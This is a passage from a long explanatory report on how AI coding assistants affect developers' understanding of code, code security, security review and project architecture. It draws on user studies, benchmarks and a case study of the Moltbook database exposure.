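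Balepur and colleagues also tested whether weak understanding makes the next change harder, as the word "debt" implies. Both groups had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button, without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better because they started from more complete games, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that difference. The adjustment is delicate because it compares an agent user with someone who reached the same score mostly by hand and may well be the better programmer, although the analysis also adjusted for results on a quiz of background skill.

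An experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI among 21 participants, though those who let the AI direct the work did struggle to understand it.

It is also unclear how long the gap lasts. Bergh (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students' recall immediately and again 48 hours later. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less of what they had worked on (41% against 53%), and they were still behind two days later. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot, which suggests the students with ChatGPT had taken in less to begin with. None of these experiments followed a team and an agent-written system over months, so they can't show whether small gaps add up. Oertel and colleagues name this as a question for further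 research.

People who have AI write code seem to know less about it shortly afterwards, unless they make an effort to study it. But most of the participants in these studies were students, and the largest program had fewer than 4,000 lines.

### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

Skeptics can reply that large teams have always owned code most of their members had never read. Storey accepts this. She cites a 1988 field study by Curtis and colleagues, which observed that no single developer understands all of a large system, and says that a team needs only enough shared understanding to make changes safely. Osmani's definition, read literally, covers only code that nobody at a company understands, but it includes code that nobody needs to change, which the narrower definition leaves out.

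In those large teams there was usually someone to ask about each part. A project's "bus factor" is the number of people who would have to leave before it loses knowledge it needs, and Storey lists a low bus factor as a warning sign. Companies did lose everyone who knew an old system, but that normally took years. When an agent adds a component that no one studies, its bus factor is zero from the first day. At the company that He and colleagues followed, about a third of pull requests had no human review by 2026, so at best only the person who prompted for each of those changes knew what was in it.

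A developer who prompts for code does know something about it. Oertel's participants found faults twice as fast in code they had prompted for as in code they had never seen. However, they had used a chatbot to produce one method at a time. A developer who runs several agents at once probably learns much less about each result.

Another reply is that people no longer need to have this knowledge themselves, because an agent can explain the code whenever they ask. An agent can read all of the shop's code in minutes and answer follow-up questions, which makes it more useful than the documents that Naur's second group relied on. Naur's argument doesn't rule this out. He held that no set of rules can capture the similarities a programmer sees between a new demand and the existing program. That counts against handbooks and methods, but a language model doesn't work from a handbook, and experiments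 are needed to find out whether it can recognize such similarities.

Explanations still can't supply a reason that nobody recorded. If asked why orders go through when the stock check fails, an agent may offer a sensible business reason that the owner never considered. People also have to want the explanation. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent summarized its work and showed each edit for approval, but its users still understood less. Ten of the 15 students in Qiao and colleagues' study said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase, and several said they had used it to produce code, not to learn about the system. In Anthropic's trial, the two people who questioned the assistant afterwards did better. Storey warns that a team may let AI write its documentation and then mistake having the documents for understanding the system.

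A more technical objection is that people need to understand a system only at the boundaries between its parts. If the service layer reliably returns an order only to someone who may see it, a reviewer can ignore how it does so. Engineers divide systems into modules largely for this reason, and understanding only the boundaries would remove most of the reading. But this works only if no code bypasses the boundaries. The shop's export bypassed the service layer, so a reviewer could have known that layer's interface perfectly and still have missed the breach. She would also have needed to know whether any other code read orders. Error handling presents a different problem, because every part does some of it and no single boundary contains it.

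### What a reviewer has to know

According to Naur, programmers who hold the theory of a program can say which part of it deals with which part of the world and justify why each part is as it is. When someone asks for something new, they can also see which existing facility it resembles and fit it in there.

In the shop, a reviewer with this knowledge could name the function that decides whether a customer may see an order and explain why the user interface must not call the data layer. If the owner asked for a second export, for suppliers, she would know where the code belongs before anyone wrote it. She doesn't need to know how the first export formats its rows, or most of what is in the forty diffs.

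Most of the experiments tested a different kind of knowledge from the kind design review requires. Oertel and colleagues, for example, planted small faults inside single methods, such as a plus changed to a minus. Predicting what will happen if someone changes or removes a piece of code is closer to a design reviewer's task. Two of the studies included such questions, and neither found a clear loss. Qiao and colleagues' students averaged 50% on them with Copilot and 57% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues found that the agent's users did not do worse on these questions but did on every other type, including questions about what a piece of code was for, which is close to the first of Naur's abilities. So the experiments only partly support the claim that AI weakens the knowledge architecture review depends on, and they used programs too small to have much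 architecture.

### How to tell whether the debt does harm

Lower quiz scores don't show that a project suffers. Osmani argues that the usual measures, such as the number of pull requests and test coverage, can all look healthy while understanding declines. Storey suggests other signals, including developers who hesitate to change the code, newcomers who take unusually long to learn it, and changes with results that surprise whoever made them. Each of these could also come from badly structured code, which can surprise even the people who know it best.

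A fair test would keep the code the same and vary only how well developers understand it. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same large agent-written system and the same agents. One group would first spend a week tracing requests through the system and explaining its parts to each other, while the other spent that week on an unrelated system. Both groups would then handle the same change requests in the same order. Before each change, the developers would write down which parts they expected it to affect. The researchers would count wrong predictions, time each change, and have outside architects judge the resulting structure without knowing which group produced it.

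If both groups did equally well with the agents, the debt would be real but harmless for that kind of work. If the untrained group took longer or left more violations of the architecture, its lack of understanding would be the likely cause, since both groups started from the same code. Naur's compiler was an uncontrolled version of this test. The patches to it did their worst damage over ten years, which suggests running the series for as long as possible.

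An ordinary team can still use predictions, even though it can't split itself into two groups. Before merging a change, the developer responsible notes which parts of the system it should affect, and later compares the note with what happened. If wrong predictions become more common as agents write more of the system, while automatic measures of its structure stay level, the team has reason to think its understanding is declining. It could then check whether the changes it predicted badly are also the ones that need repair.

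## Do developers with AI assistants write less secure code and trust it more?

A security hole can sit in working code for years without breaking anything, so a team depends on somebody noticing it while writing or reviewing the code. Two experiments from 2022 tested whether AI assistants make people worse at noticing such holes. Both used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code that is now obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Their findings about how people behaved are still useful, and later studies have partly confirmed them.

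### Five short functions

The more widely cited experiment is reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2022). Its 47 participants were 66% undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 of them to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone had two hours and could search the web. People with the assistant could also type requests into a panel and copy the results into their code. The researchers told both groups in the instructions that the problems were related to security.

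The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague. The other five each required one or two short functions and had an easy solution that worked but was unsafe. One task, for example, was to write a JavaScript function that adds a name and an age to a database table. The easy way is to paste the name into the text of the database command. That works for ordinary names, but someone who enters part of a command as their name can make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. A safe function sends the command and the name separately.

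Two researchers read all the answers, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. They then defined "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure" for each task. For example, the file task required a function that opened files in one directory and refused all others. A user could get out of that directory by putting ".." in the path or by using a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Answers that blocked both routes were secure, those that blocked only one were partially secure, and those that blocked neither were insecure. Two raters scored every answer and mostly agreed.

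| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

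The remaining answers were partially secure, had a lesser fault or could not be rated, often because the code did not run.

People with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. In the encryption task, they were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as one that swaps each letter for another. In the signing task, their most common mistake was poor randomness from the library the assistant had chosen. In the file task, the assistant's code typically checked that a path began with the right directory name, but a symbolic link can bypass that check.

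Results on the C task were mixed. The group with the assistant gave secure answers slightly more often but also had significantly more integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. None of the group's secure answers fully solved the problem, because each left out the required commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or did not work.

These percentages come from few people. In the signing task, the 3% is one person and the 21% is three. The paper is also inconsistent about the database task. In its text, 7% of the group without the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, but in its table, 21% of that group's answers are insecure. The paper's claim of statistical significance for this task appears to depend on the lower figure.

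The two groups might also have differed in background, so Perry and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a secure answer. They controlled for whether participants had taken a security class, whether they were students and how many years they had programmed. Across all five tasks, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the individual tasks, the effect was clearest for encryption, with a p-value of 0.018. But running five tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.01, which the encryption result did not meet.

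The abstract nevertheless says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". That claim is based on comparisons within single tasks, without the controls. The assistant probably made these participants' code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. For comparison, never having taken a security class was associated with about the same drop in the odds.

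### Who trusted the assistant?

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. In all five tasks, the average rating was higher among people with the assistant. Among those who gave insecure answers to the encryption task, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although only two people in the group without it gave insecure answers.

Among participants who had the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. In the file task, trust averaged 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones. The gap was similar in the signing task (1.0 against 3.53), but the 1.0 is the rating of the only person who got that task right.

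Distrust may have led people to check the code. People who knew more about security may also have both distrusted the assistant and written safer code. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 6.7% of the assistant's outputs, while the others copied 25.3%. The researchers randomized access to the assistant but not trust in it, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

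Perry and colleagues also compared each submitted answer with the most similar code the assistant had produced for that person, and concluded that 87% of the secure answers had required significant edits. Their measure doesn't separate heavily edited suggestions from code written from scratch, so the figure may overstate how much people edited. Still, few of the secure answers were unchanged or lightly edited assistant output.

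One participant's approach to the signing task would look responsible to most reviewers. The assistant's code lacked an import line, and the participant used the error messages to identify the missing library. They then wrote tests to check that the function signed messages correctly, and submitted it when the tests passed. The function was correct but insecure, and those tests could not have revealed the problem. The export in the hypothetical shop passed its test in the same way.

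### A similar experiment with a milder result

The other 2022 experiment, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues), found no clear harm. The 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite data or crash the program. Half of the students had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed.

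Three of the researchers read all of the code without knowing which group it came from, which took 66 person-hours. Sandoval and colleagues then tested whether they could rule out that the assistant raised the rate of severe security bugs per line by more than 10%, rather than whether the two groups differed. Medical researchers use the same kind of test to show that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. Sandoval's team could rule out such an increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% is the limit they chose for the test, and the average rate they measured was lower in the group with the assistant.

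The rate of bugs per line doesn't measure the total. Students with the assistant produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe bugs in them, while the others produced 139 functions with 290 severe bugs. The number of severe bugs per function hardly differed (2.21 against 2.09), but anyone reviewing the first group's work would have had 56% more of them to find, mostly because the assistant helped students finish more functions.

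Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs came from. In the assisted group, students typed 60% of the code by hand, and that code contained 63% of the bugs, so people and the model made mistakes at about the same rate. One serious bug was storing the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name. For 17 of the 24 students with this bug, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received the faulty suggestion 69 times and accepted it five times. When a student wrote the bug first, the assistant often suggested it later elsewhere.

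Perry and colleagues suggest that the programming language explains why the two experiments disagreed, since their C task was the only one that didn't link the assistant to less secure code. But no participant copied the assistant's output in that task, partly because it kept answering in other languages, so the task is a poor test of the assistant's C code. A weak model is unlikely to be the reason for the disagreement, since Perry and colleagues used the more powerful model and got the worse result.

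The kind of decision involved seems a better explanation. Sandoval's students faced the same memory hazards repeatedly and often missed them with or without an assistant. In Perry's Python tasks, security often depended on one choice, such as which cipher or library to use, and the assistant could make that choice for the participant. People without it had to look for a library themselves and might have read a warning in its documentation. Sandoval's assistant also completed only a few lines at a time, while Perry's could return a whole solution. With this many differences, and only 14 people in Perry's comparison group, nobody can say which one mattered most.

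### What professionals say and do

Professionals describe themselves as more careful than Perry's students were. In 2023 and 2024, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals, who averaged 14.6 years in the industry, and read 190 Reddit posts and comments for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). The interviewees generally mistrusted the assistants' suggestions and said they checked them much as they would a person's code. They still used assistants widely for security-critical work, such as listing possible threats to a system and looking for vulnerabilities.

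These interviewees were unusually confident. They averaged 55 on a questionnaire about their secure development skills, while typical freelancers from one of the platforms they came from had scored 24. They may well be as careful as they say, but interviews can't confirm it. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code and fewer than half consistently checked it.

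For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals about security, then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Most interviewees rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Yet at most two of the 14 mentioned security in their first request (the paper reports none in one place and implies two in another). Only two noticed a security problem that the task description had not pointed out.

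One of those two had asked the agent for code to let users update their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. She saw the problem at once. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it brought up denial-of-service attacks, which he had not thought of. They were in different experience groups, and experience did not reliably predict who would notice a problem.

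The study was small and had no comparison group, so the 12 who noticed nothing might have done no better without the agent. They also knew that nobody would use the code. One said he was satisfied with the result for the study but would not have been at work.

Bappy and colleagues argue that with AI assistants, thinking about security shifts from when code is written to when it is reviewed. Someone who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think about forged requests while doing so. If an agent makes that decision, nobody considers it until a person reads the code, often under time pressure.

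### Does the gap persist with newer assistants?

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, ran a controlled experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it, and the researchers varied the order. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to connect a program to a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a protocol that grants access without revealing the user's password. The researchers told participants that their code would be evaluated for security.

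None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. None of the encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic. The OAuth code always lacked the value that protects users against forged requests by tying Google's reply to the session that requested it. A few mistakes were slightly less common with Copilot, but the differences were not statistically significant.

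So the gap that Perry and colleagues reported did not appear here. But this study could hardly have detected a difference in how many people wrote fully secure code, because nobody did in either condition. Copilot made people much more likely to produce working code. With it, 20 of 22 people completed the OAuth task, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. This matters for security because a company is much more likely to release an insecure program that works than one that doesn't.

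Overconfidence was common in both conditions. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved the task securely. Across the two tasks, they disagreed for eight of the 44 answers written without Copilot and three of the 44 written with it. The difference was in the same direction as in Perry's study but was not statistically significant. The counts leave out people who chose the neutral option, some of whom may have had doubts.

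Older work that Mousavi and colleagues summarize is also inconsistent. In a 2024 study by Asare and colleagues with 25 students and professionals, Copilot improved security on the more complex problem but had no significant effect on the simpler one. Gəruslu and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of AI-generated code and also found reports of both better and worse security. They list the developer's expertise and the wording of the request among the main influences.

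These results don't settle the question for current agents. Mousavi's participants used a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model several generations old, and Bappy's used Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Neither study compared people with and without an agent.

### Nobody asks for security

All three groups of participants rarely asked for secure code. Only 1% of the requests in Perry's experiment mentioned security or safety. Two of Mousavi's 44 developers deliberately raised security, even though everyone knew the researchers would evaluate it. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any certificate from any server. Copilot fixed this when he asked it to check its work. The other developer asked for a security review and received sensible advice, but ended the task without following it.

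*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) concludes from Perry's experiment that people who don't state a security requirement get whatever the model does by default. It also cites Deng and colleagues, who ran 360 trials with coding agents and found that simple changes to the request were the most effective remedy.

Mousavi and colleagues tested one such change by reopening 38 of their participants' sessions and asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot was better at replacing unsafe settings than at detecting missing steps. It corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the missing name checks. In the OAuth programs, it neither added nor mentioned the missing protection against forged requests.

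A model can often recognize faults in its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs in which an automatic prover had confirmed a vulnerability, and asked them to look for security problems. They flagged 70 of the 89. Since every program was faulty, the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms. But it suggests that some insecure code comes from models not using knowledge they have, which routinely asking for a security review could partly correct.

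### From short functions to a large system

These experiments apply most directly to the developer who prompts for a change and is often the only person to look at it. She is in nearly the same position as Perry's participants because the code appears to do what she wanted and nobody else will check whether it is safe.

A separate reviewer didn't ask for the code and has less reason to want it finished, so she may be more skeptical than its author. None of these experiments tested such a reviewer, but they suggest that she shouldn't rely much on the author's opinion that a change is secure, whether or not an agent wrote it, because even without AI, most of Mousavi's developers didn't recognize that their code was insecure. She would learn more by asking the author the kind of question Parnas and Weiss recommended, which somebody who has only run the tests can't answer.

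The error rates don't apply to large systems. Perry's participants used an obsolete model, and many of their mistakes were well-known faults, such as SQL injection, that current models may avoid more often. Each task was small enough for one person to see everything that made it safe or unsafe. The woman who caught the flaw in the profile code only had to read one function and know that users can forge requests. A reviewer can't tell from one function whether the shop's export is safe. Faults that span a system like this are harder to find than any in these experiments.

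Trust may also grow over longer than a two-hour session. Bappy and colleagues cite automation research in which people trusted a tool more as its average performance improved, and so became less likely to notice its occasional failures. Someone who has approved thirty-nine sound features from the same agent may therefore spend very little time reviewing the fortieth, which in the shop could be the export.

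## Can reviewers judge the security of a whole system?

Some security holes are implementation bugs, where code carries out a sound plan badly. If the shop's search page is open to SQL injection, the plan of looking up products by name is fine, and a programmer can fix the bug in one line. Other holes are design flaws, which come from the plan for how the parts of the system fit together and remain even when every function does what its author intended. If the shop had no agreed place for checking permissions, and each feature did its own check or had none, a reviewer couldn't point to one faulty line.

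The export problem is partly a bug and partly a design flaw. A programmer could fix the export by adding the missing permission check, but the data layer returns orders to any code that calls it, so the next feature could have the same problem. A reviewer who reports only the missing check leaves the design flaw in place.

### A threat model for the shop

To find such flaws, a reviewer can start from what an attacker might want instead of from the diffs. She writes a threat model, which is an account of what the system has to protect, who might try to get at it, how they could do so and what stops them. Much of the work is finding the trust boundaries, the points where requests or data cross from something the system shouldn't trust into something it does. For the shop, she might proceed like this:

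1. She lists what needs protection. Customers' orders are near the top, because they contain names, addresses and purchases.
2. She marks the trust boundaries. One runs between customers' browsers and the shop's server, since anyone can send the server a request that the shop's own pages would never produce. Hiding the export button from customers therefore protects nothing. Another runs in front of the data layer, which relies on its callers to have checked permission.
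3. She describes a threat as a concrete event, such as a signed-in customer obtaining somebody else's orders.
4. She searches the code for every place that reads orders from the data layer and follows each path outward to whatever triggers it. For each path, she writes down the function that decides whether this user may see these orders.

| Code that reads orders | Who can trigger it | Where the code checks permission |
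|---|---|---|
| Order history | Any customer | Ownership check in the service layer |
| Staff order page | Any customer who finds the address | Role check in the service layer |
| Nightly sales totals | Nobody (a timer starts it) | Nowhere |
| Spreadsheet export | Any customer who finds the address | Nowhere |

The last row is the breach. The row for the nightly totals has no check either, but it is harmless because no user requests the totals and they contain no customer's details. The reviewer can dismiss that row only if she knows what the totals are for and who receives them.

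She has to trace the paths in the code, because the shop's diagram shows only the intended ones.

This review takes much less reading than going through all forty diffs. If six of the features read orders, she follows six paths, however long the other thirty-four are. But she has to think of the right threats, and her search has to find every path. If a feature copies orders into a log file, a search for calls to the data layer will find the copying but won't show who can read the log.

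Once she has found the breach, she can ask for a fix to the design as well as to the export. For example, the data layer could return orders only if the caller passes the identity of a user who is allowed to see them. A future feature that left out the check would then fail its first test.

### How well do people find flaws by reading?

Most reviewers read the change without a threat model. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Each participant got one of two versions, both containing a vulnerability that they could find from the visible code alone. One version was open to SQL injection. The other accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

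Of the 80 people who reviewed the code with the injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 people (21%) who reviewed the code with the unchecked quantity found that flaw. The researchers then told people that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the injection. Another 7 found the unchecked quantity, but 45 of the 66 still missed it.

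Both faults come from trusting user input, and a programmer would fix them in much the same way. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the injection looks, since textbooks are full of such queries. The shop's export doesn't look familiar in that way.

A second experiment, in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether reviewers do better when asked to think about security. The 150 participants received a code change with two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive user data to a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one noticed the leak and seven noticed MD5. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the leak and 25 found MD5.

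In a study by Braz and colleagues, such instructions raised detection across the two vulnerabilities from 12% to 54%, a large gain for a sentence or two of instruction. Braz and colleagues report that people became eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the detection rate itself rose to about four and a half times its original level. Some people who missed the flaws said they had been looking at other things, such as structure and readability. One had assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

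Two other groups got both the instruction and a checklist, which the researchers shortened for one group to the items relevant to the change. Neither group did significantly better than people who had only the instruction. Participants marked each item as yes, no or irrelevant, so they could complete the checklist without studying the code, which is what Parnas and Weiss disliked about such questions. A checklist that made reviewers name the function protecting each piece of data might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

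These were single changes. Edmundson and colleagues tested review of a whole application, asking 30 hired developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites this experiment as evidence that manual security review is not very effective.

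Flaws that come from a misunderstanding seem harder to find than simple errors. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, studied 94 programs from a contest held before coding agents existed. Teams had just under two weeks to build a small system, such as a bank server and a cash machine, and then attacked each other's programs with access to the source code. In 78% of the projects, the team had misunderstood a security concept. Several teams, for instance, encrypted their data to stop outsiders from reading it but did nothing to stop them from altering it. In 21% of the projects, the team had chosen a sound approach but made a simple error in carrying it out. Some projects could have both kinds of fault.

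Rival teams exploited 97% of the simple mistakes and 71% of the vulnerabilities that came from misunderstandings. Part of that gap reflects how hard the flaws were to exploit, since a team had to demonstrate a working attack and may have noticed flaws it couldn't use. Still, the teams were motivated, many of their members had taken security courses, and the programs were typically around a thousand lines long.

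Votipka and colleagues also found that teams made fewer simple mistakes when they avoided duplicating security-critical code. That supports keeping the shop's permission check in one place, because there are fewer copies to get wrong and fewer for a reviewer to find.

### What agents build when nobody mentions security

Reviewers would have less to find if agents made these decisions well. Several benchmarks now test whether they do in "vibe coding", where a person describes what the software should do, lets an agent write it, and reads little or none of the code. An early benchmark, *BaxBench* (2025), combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks into 392 tasks, each to build the server side of an application. It found that even the leading models of the time rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

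In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on existing projects, using a benchmark called SusVibes. They chose 186 features that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later fixed, in open-source Python projects averaging 236,000 lines. They removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, and tested separately whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. The setup that completed the most features used Claude 4 Sonnet. It got 57% of the features working, but only 11.8% of all the features were both working and secure. No other setup exceeded 12.9% for features that were both working and secure.

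These agents had a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues named the type of weakness to avoid, Claude's joint score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. But all 186 tasks were chosen because people had failed them the first time, so the scores don't show that agents are worse than people.

The most recent results come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the function that contained the vulnerability. In the next, it writes the whole file, and in the largest it rebuilds a section of the project, about 4,100 lines on average. The instructions never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and try the original attack on the running program.

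Six leading agents got between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks working. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1%. Success depended heavily on the type of weakness:

| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Working and secure, all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Check sizes and limits before using memory | 34.3% |
| Injection | Keep users' input from running as a command | 23.9% |
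| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact addresses that users shouldn't reach through the server | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that this user shouldn't see | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can see. A careful programmer checks the size of a list as part of writing good code, but the code doesn't contain the rule about which customer details a page may reveal. The lowest scores may therefore partly reflect what the instructions left out, and a person with the same instructions might have done little better. Each of these scores is also based on only seven or eight vulnerabilities.

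Adding one sentence asking for secure code greatly improved the results of three of the four agents tested with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Asking human reviewers to look for security problems has a similar effect. However, scores for information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom, which would be consistent with the agents lacking the policy itself and not just a reminder to apply it.

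For every agent, the share of code that both worked and was secure stayed level or rose between the smallest task and the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the existing code around a gap may lead an agent to reproduce the original vulnerability, while an agent that builds a larger part chooses its own checks. If so, the agent building the shop's feature forty-one would be more likely to copy the export.

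The 25.1% does not estimate how much agent-written code is secure, because the tasks come from known vulnerabilities and the selection favored difficult ones. Several of the researchers also work on Qwen, one of the models they tested, and used it to help write the tests and instructions. Qwen's scores were in the middle of the group.

### Flaws in live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) avoids the problem of hand-picked tasks by studying real applications. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, then audited a random sample of 200 from the web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors examined each one in four separate passes. The researchers merged duplicate reports and used another agent to discard those that didn't hold up, then two of them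 checked every remaining report by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and found at least one in 182 of the 200 applications (91%).

Broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may do what, was the largest category and appeared in 64% of the applications. The study had no comparison group of human-written applications, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Most of the applications were small and quickly built, with a median of about 8,000 lines and eight days of development across the whole collection.

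The researchers traced 110 of the vulnerabilities to protections that an agent had applied in one part of the code but not in others. In some cases, new code bypassed a check that the rest of the application used, as the shop's export did. In others, the agent added a check to new features but not to old ones. For example, one application required a key for its new set of addresses but still let anyone use 11 older ones.

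Applications of more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities, compared with 2.1 in those of up to 5,000 lines. The larger applications had fewer vulnerabilities per thousand lines, perhaps because much of their code was harmless or because the auditors missed more. Deng and colleagues had two outside researchers independently audit 20 applications, and the researchers found nothing that the original process had missed. This doesn't show whether an audit would be as thorough on systems of hundreds of thousands of lines.

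*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a security flaw that Wiz's researchers found in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's founder said publicly that he had a vision for its architecture but had not written a single line of the code. In January 2026, the researchers found within minutes that anyone could read and change its entire database, which held private messages, about 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million keys that gave control of agents' accounts.

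Moltbook's site sent each visitor's browser a key to the database. This is normal for the database service it used, provided that rules inside the database limit which rows each user can reach, but Moltbook had no such rules. In threat-model terms, its designers put the trust boundary at the database but did not enforce it. A reviewer who read only the page's code would have seen nothing unusual about the key.

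The repair took four rounds over about three hours. Moltbook's team first closed three tables, then several more. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit posts and, after the team fixed that, Wiz found more open tables. Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but the repeated repairs make the exposure look more like a design flaw that the team treated as a series of bugs. A rule denying access to every table by default would have covered them all.

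People have made the same mistake without AI, and the account doesn't show whether Moltbook's agent had any instructions about access. But other AI-built sites have had this problem too. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 that describes insufficient row rules in databases behind sites built with Lovable, an AI development platform.

### What scanners can find and what they can't know

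Scanners, which search code and settings for known kinds of weakness, are useful for flaws that look much the same in every system. They can trace a user's input into a database command, or flag the use of MD5, passwords in the source code, and libraries with published vulnerabilities. They can also find some flaws that affect a whole system. For example, a scan of the database settings would reveal Moltbook's missing rules, and Wiz recommends that hosting platforms run such scans automatically.

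A missing permission check is harder to detect, because there is no faulty code to match. A tool can still compare the parts of a system and list every path that lacks a check the others have. In the shop, it would list the export and the nightly totals, and someone who knows the shop would have to decide which is a problem. If the totals run inside the service layer, an automatic dependency rule would flag only the export. But it would miss any feature that goes through the service layer but skips the check there.

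Some security flaws involve no inconsistency in the code. Suppose the staff order page shows every customer's home address and full purchase history to temporary packers, who need only today's items. Every request passes the role check, and the code is consistent throughout. But the rule gives packers too much access, and neither a scanner nor a reviewer can detect this unless the owner has said what packers should see.

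The owner could write that down as a short table of roles and the data each may see. A tester could then sign in under each role, request every web address in the shop and compare the results with the table. If the export's own test had run as a customer instead of a manager, it would still have downloaded every order, and the tester would have immediately recognized the breach.

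## What happens to a project's architecture after it adopts coding agents?

A project's structure usually becomes tangled over many changes, so researchers have to follow projects over time to find out whether agents cause this. Larsen and Moghaddam followed open-source Java projects and found no clear increase in structural problems in the first six months after the projects adopted agents. Other researchers used similar methods on different projects and found that the code itself became more complicated.

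Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 projects that had adopted agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use when the researchers chose them. They identified adopters by traces in the repository, such as a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the agent or a commit that credits an AI tool as co-author. They analyzed monthly snapshots of each project over 13 months, from six months before the month of adoption to six months after it.

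### Four kinds of structural problem

The researchers used Arcan, a program that works out which parts of a Java system depend on which. It counted four architectural smells:

- A cyclic dependency is a circular chain. If the shop's orders package imports the discounts package, and the discounts package imports the orders package, a developer can't safely change either one without looking at the other.
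- An unstable dependency occurs when a package relies on one that is less stable than itself. A package counts as stable if many others depend on it and it depends on few.
- A hub-like dependency is a component that depends on many others and that many others depend on, so changes can spread through it in both directions.
- A god component is an oversized package that does too many jobs.

Smells tend to accumulate as any project grows, so comparing a project before and after adoption would attribute to agents some smells that would have appeared anyway. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. If an adopter goes from 100 smells to 115 while similar projects go from 100 to 110 over the same months, the method attributes only the gap between 110 and 115, about 5%, to the agents.

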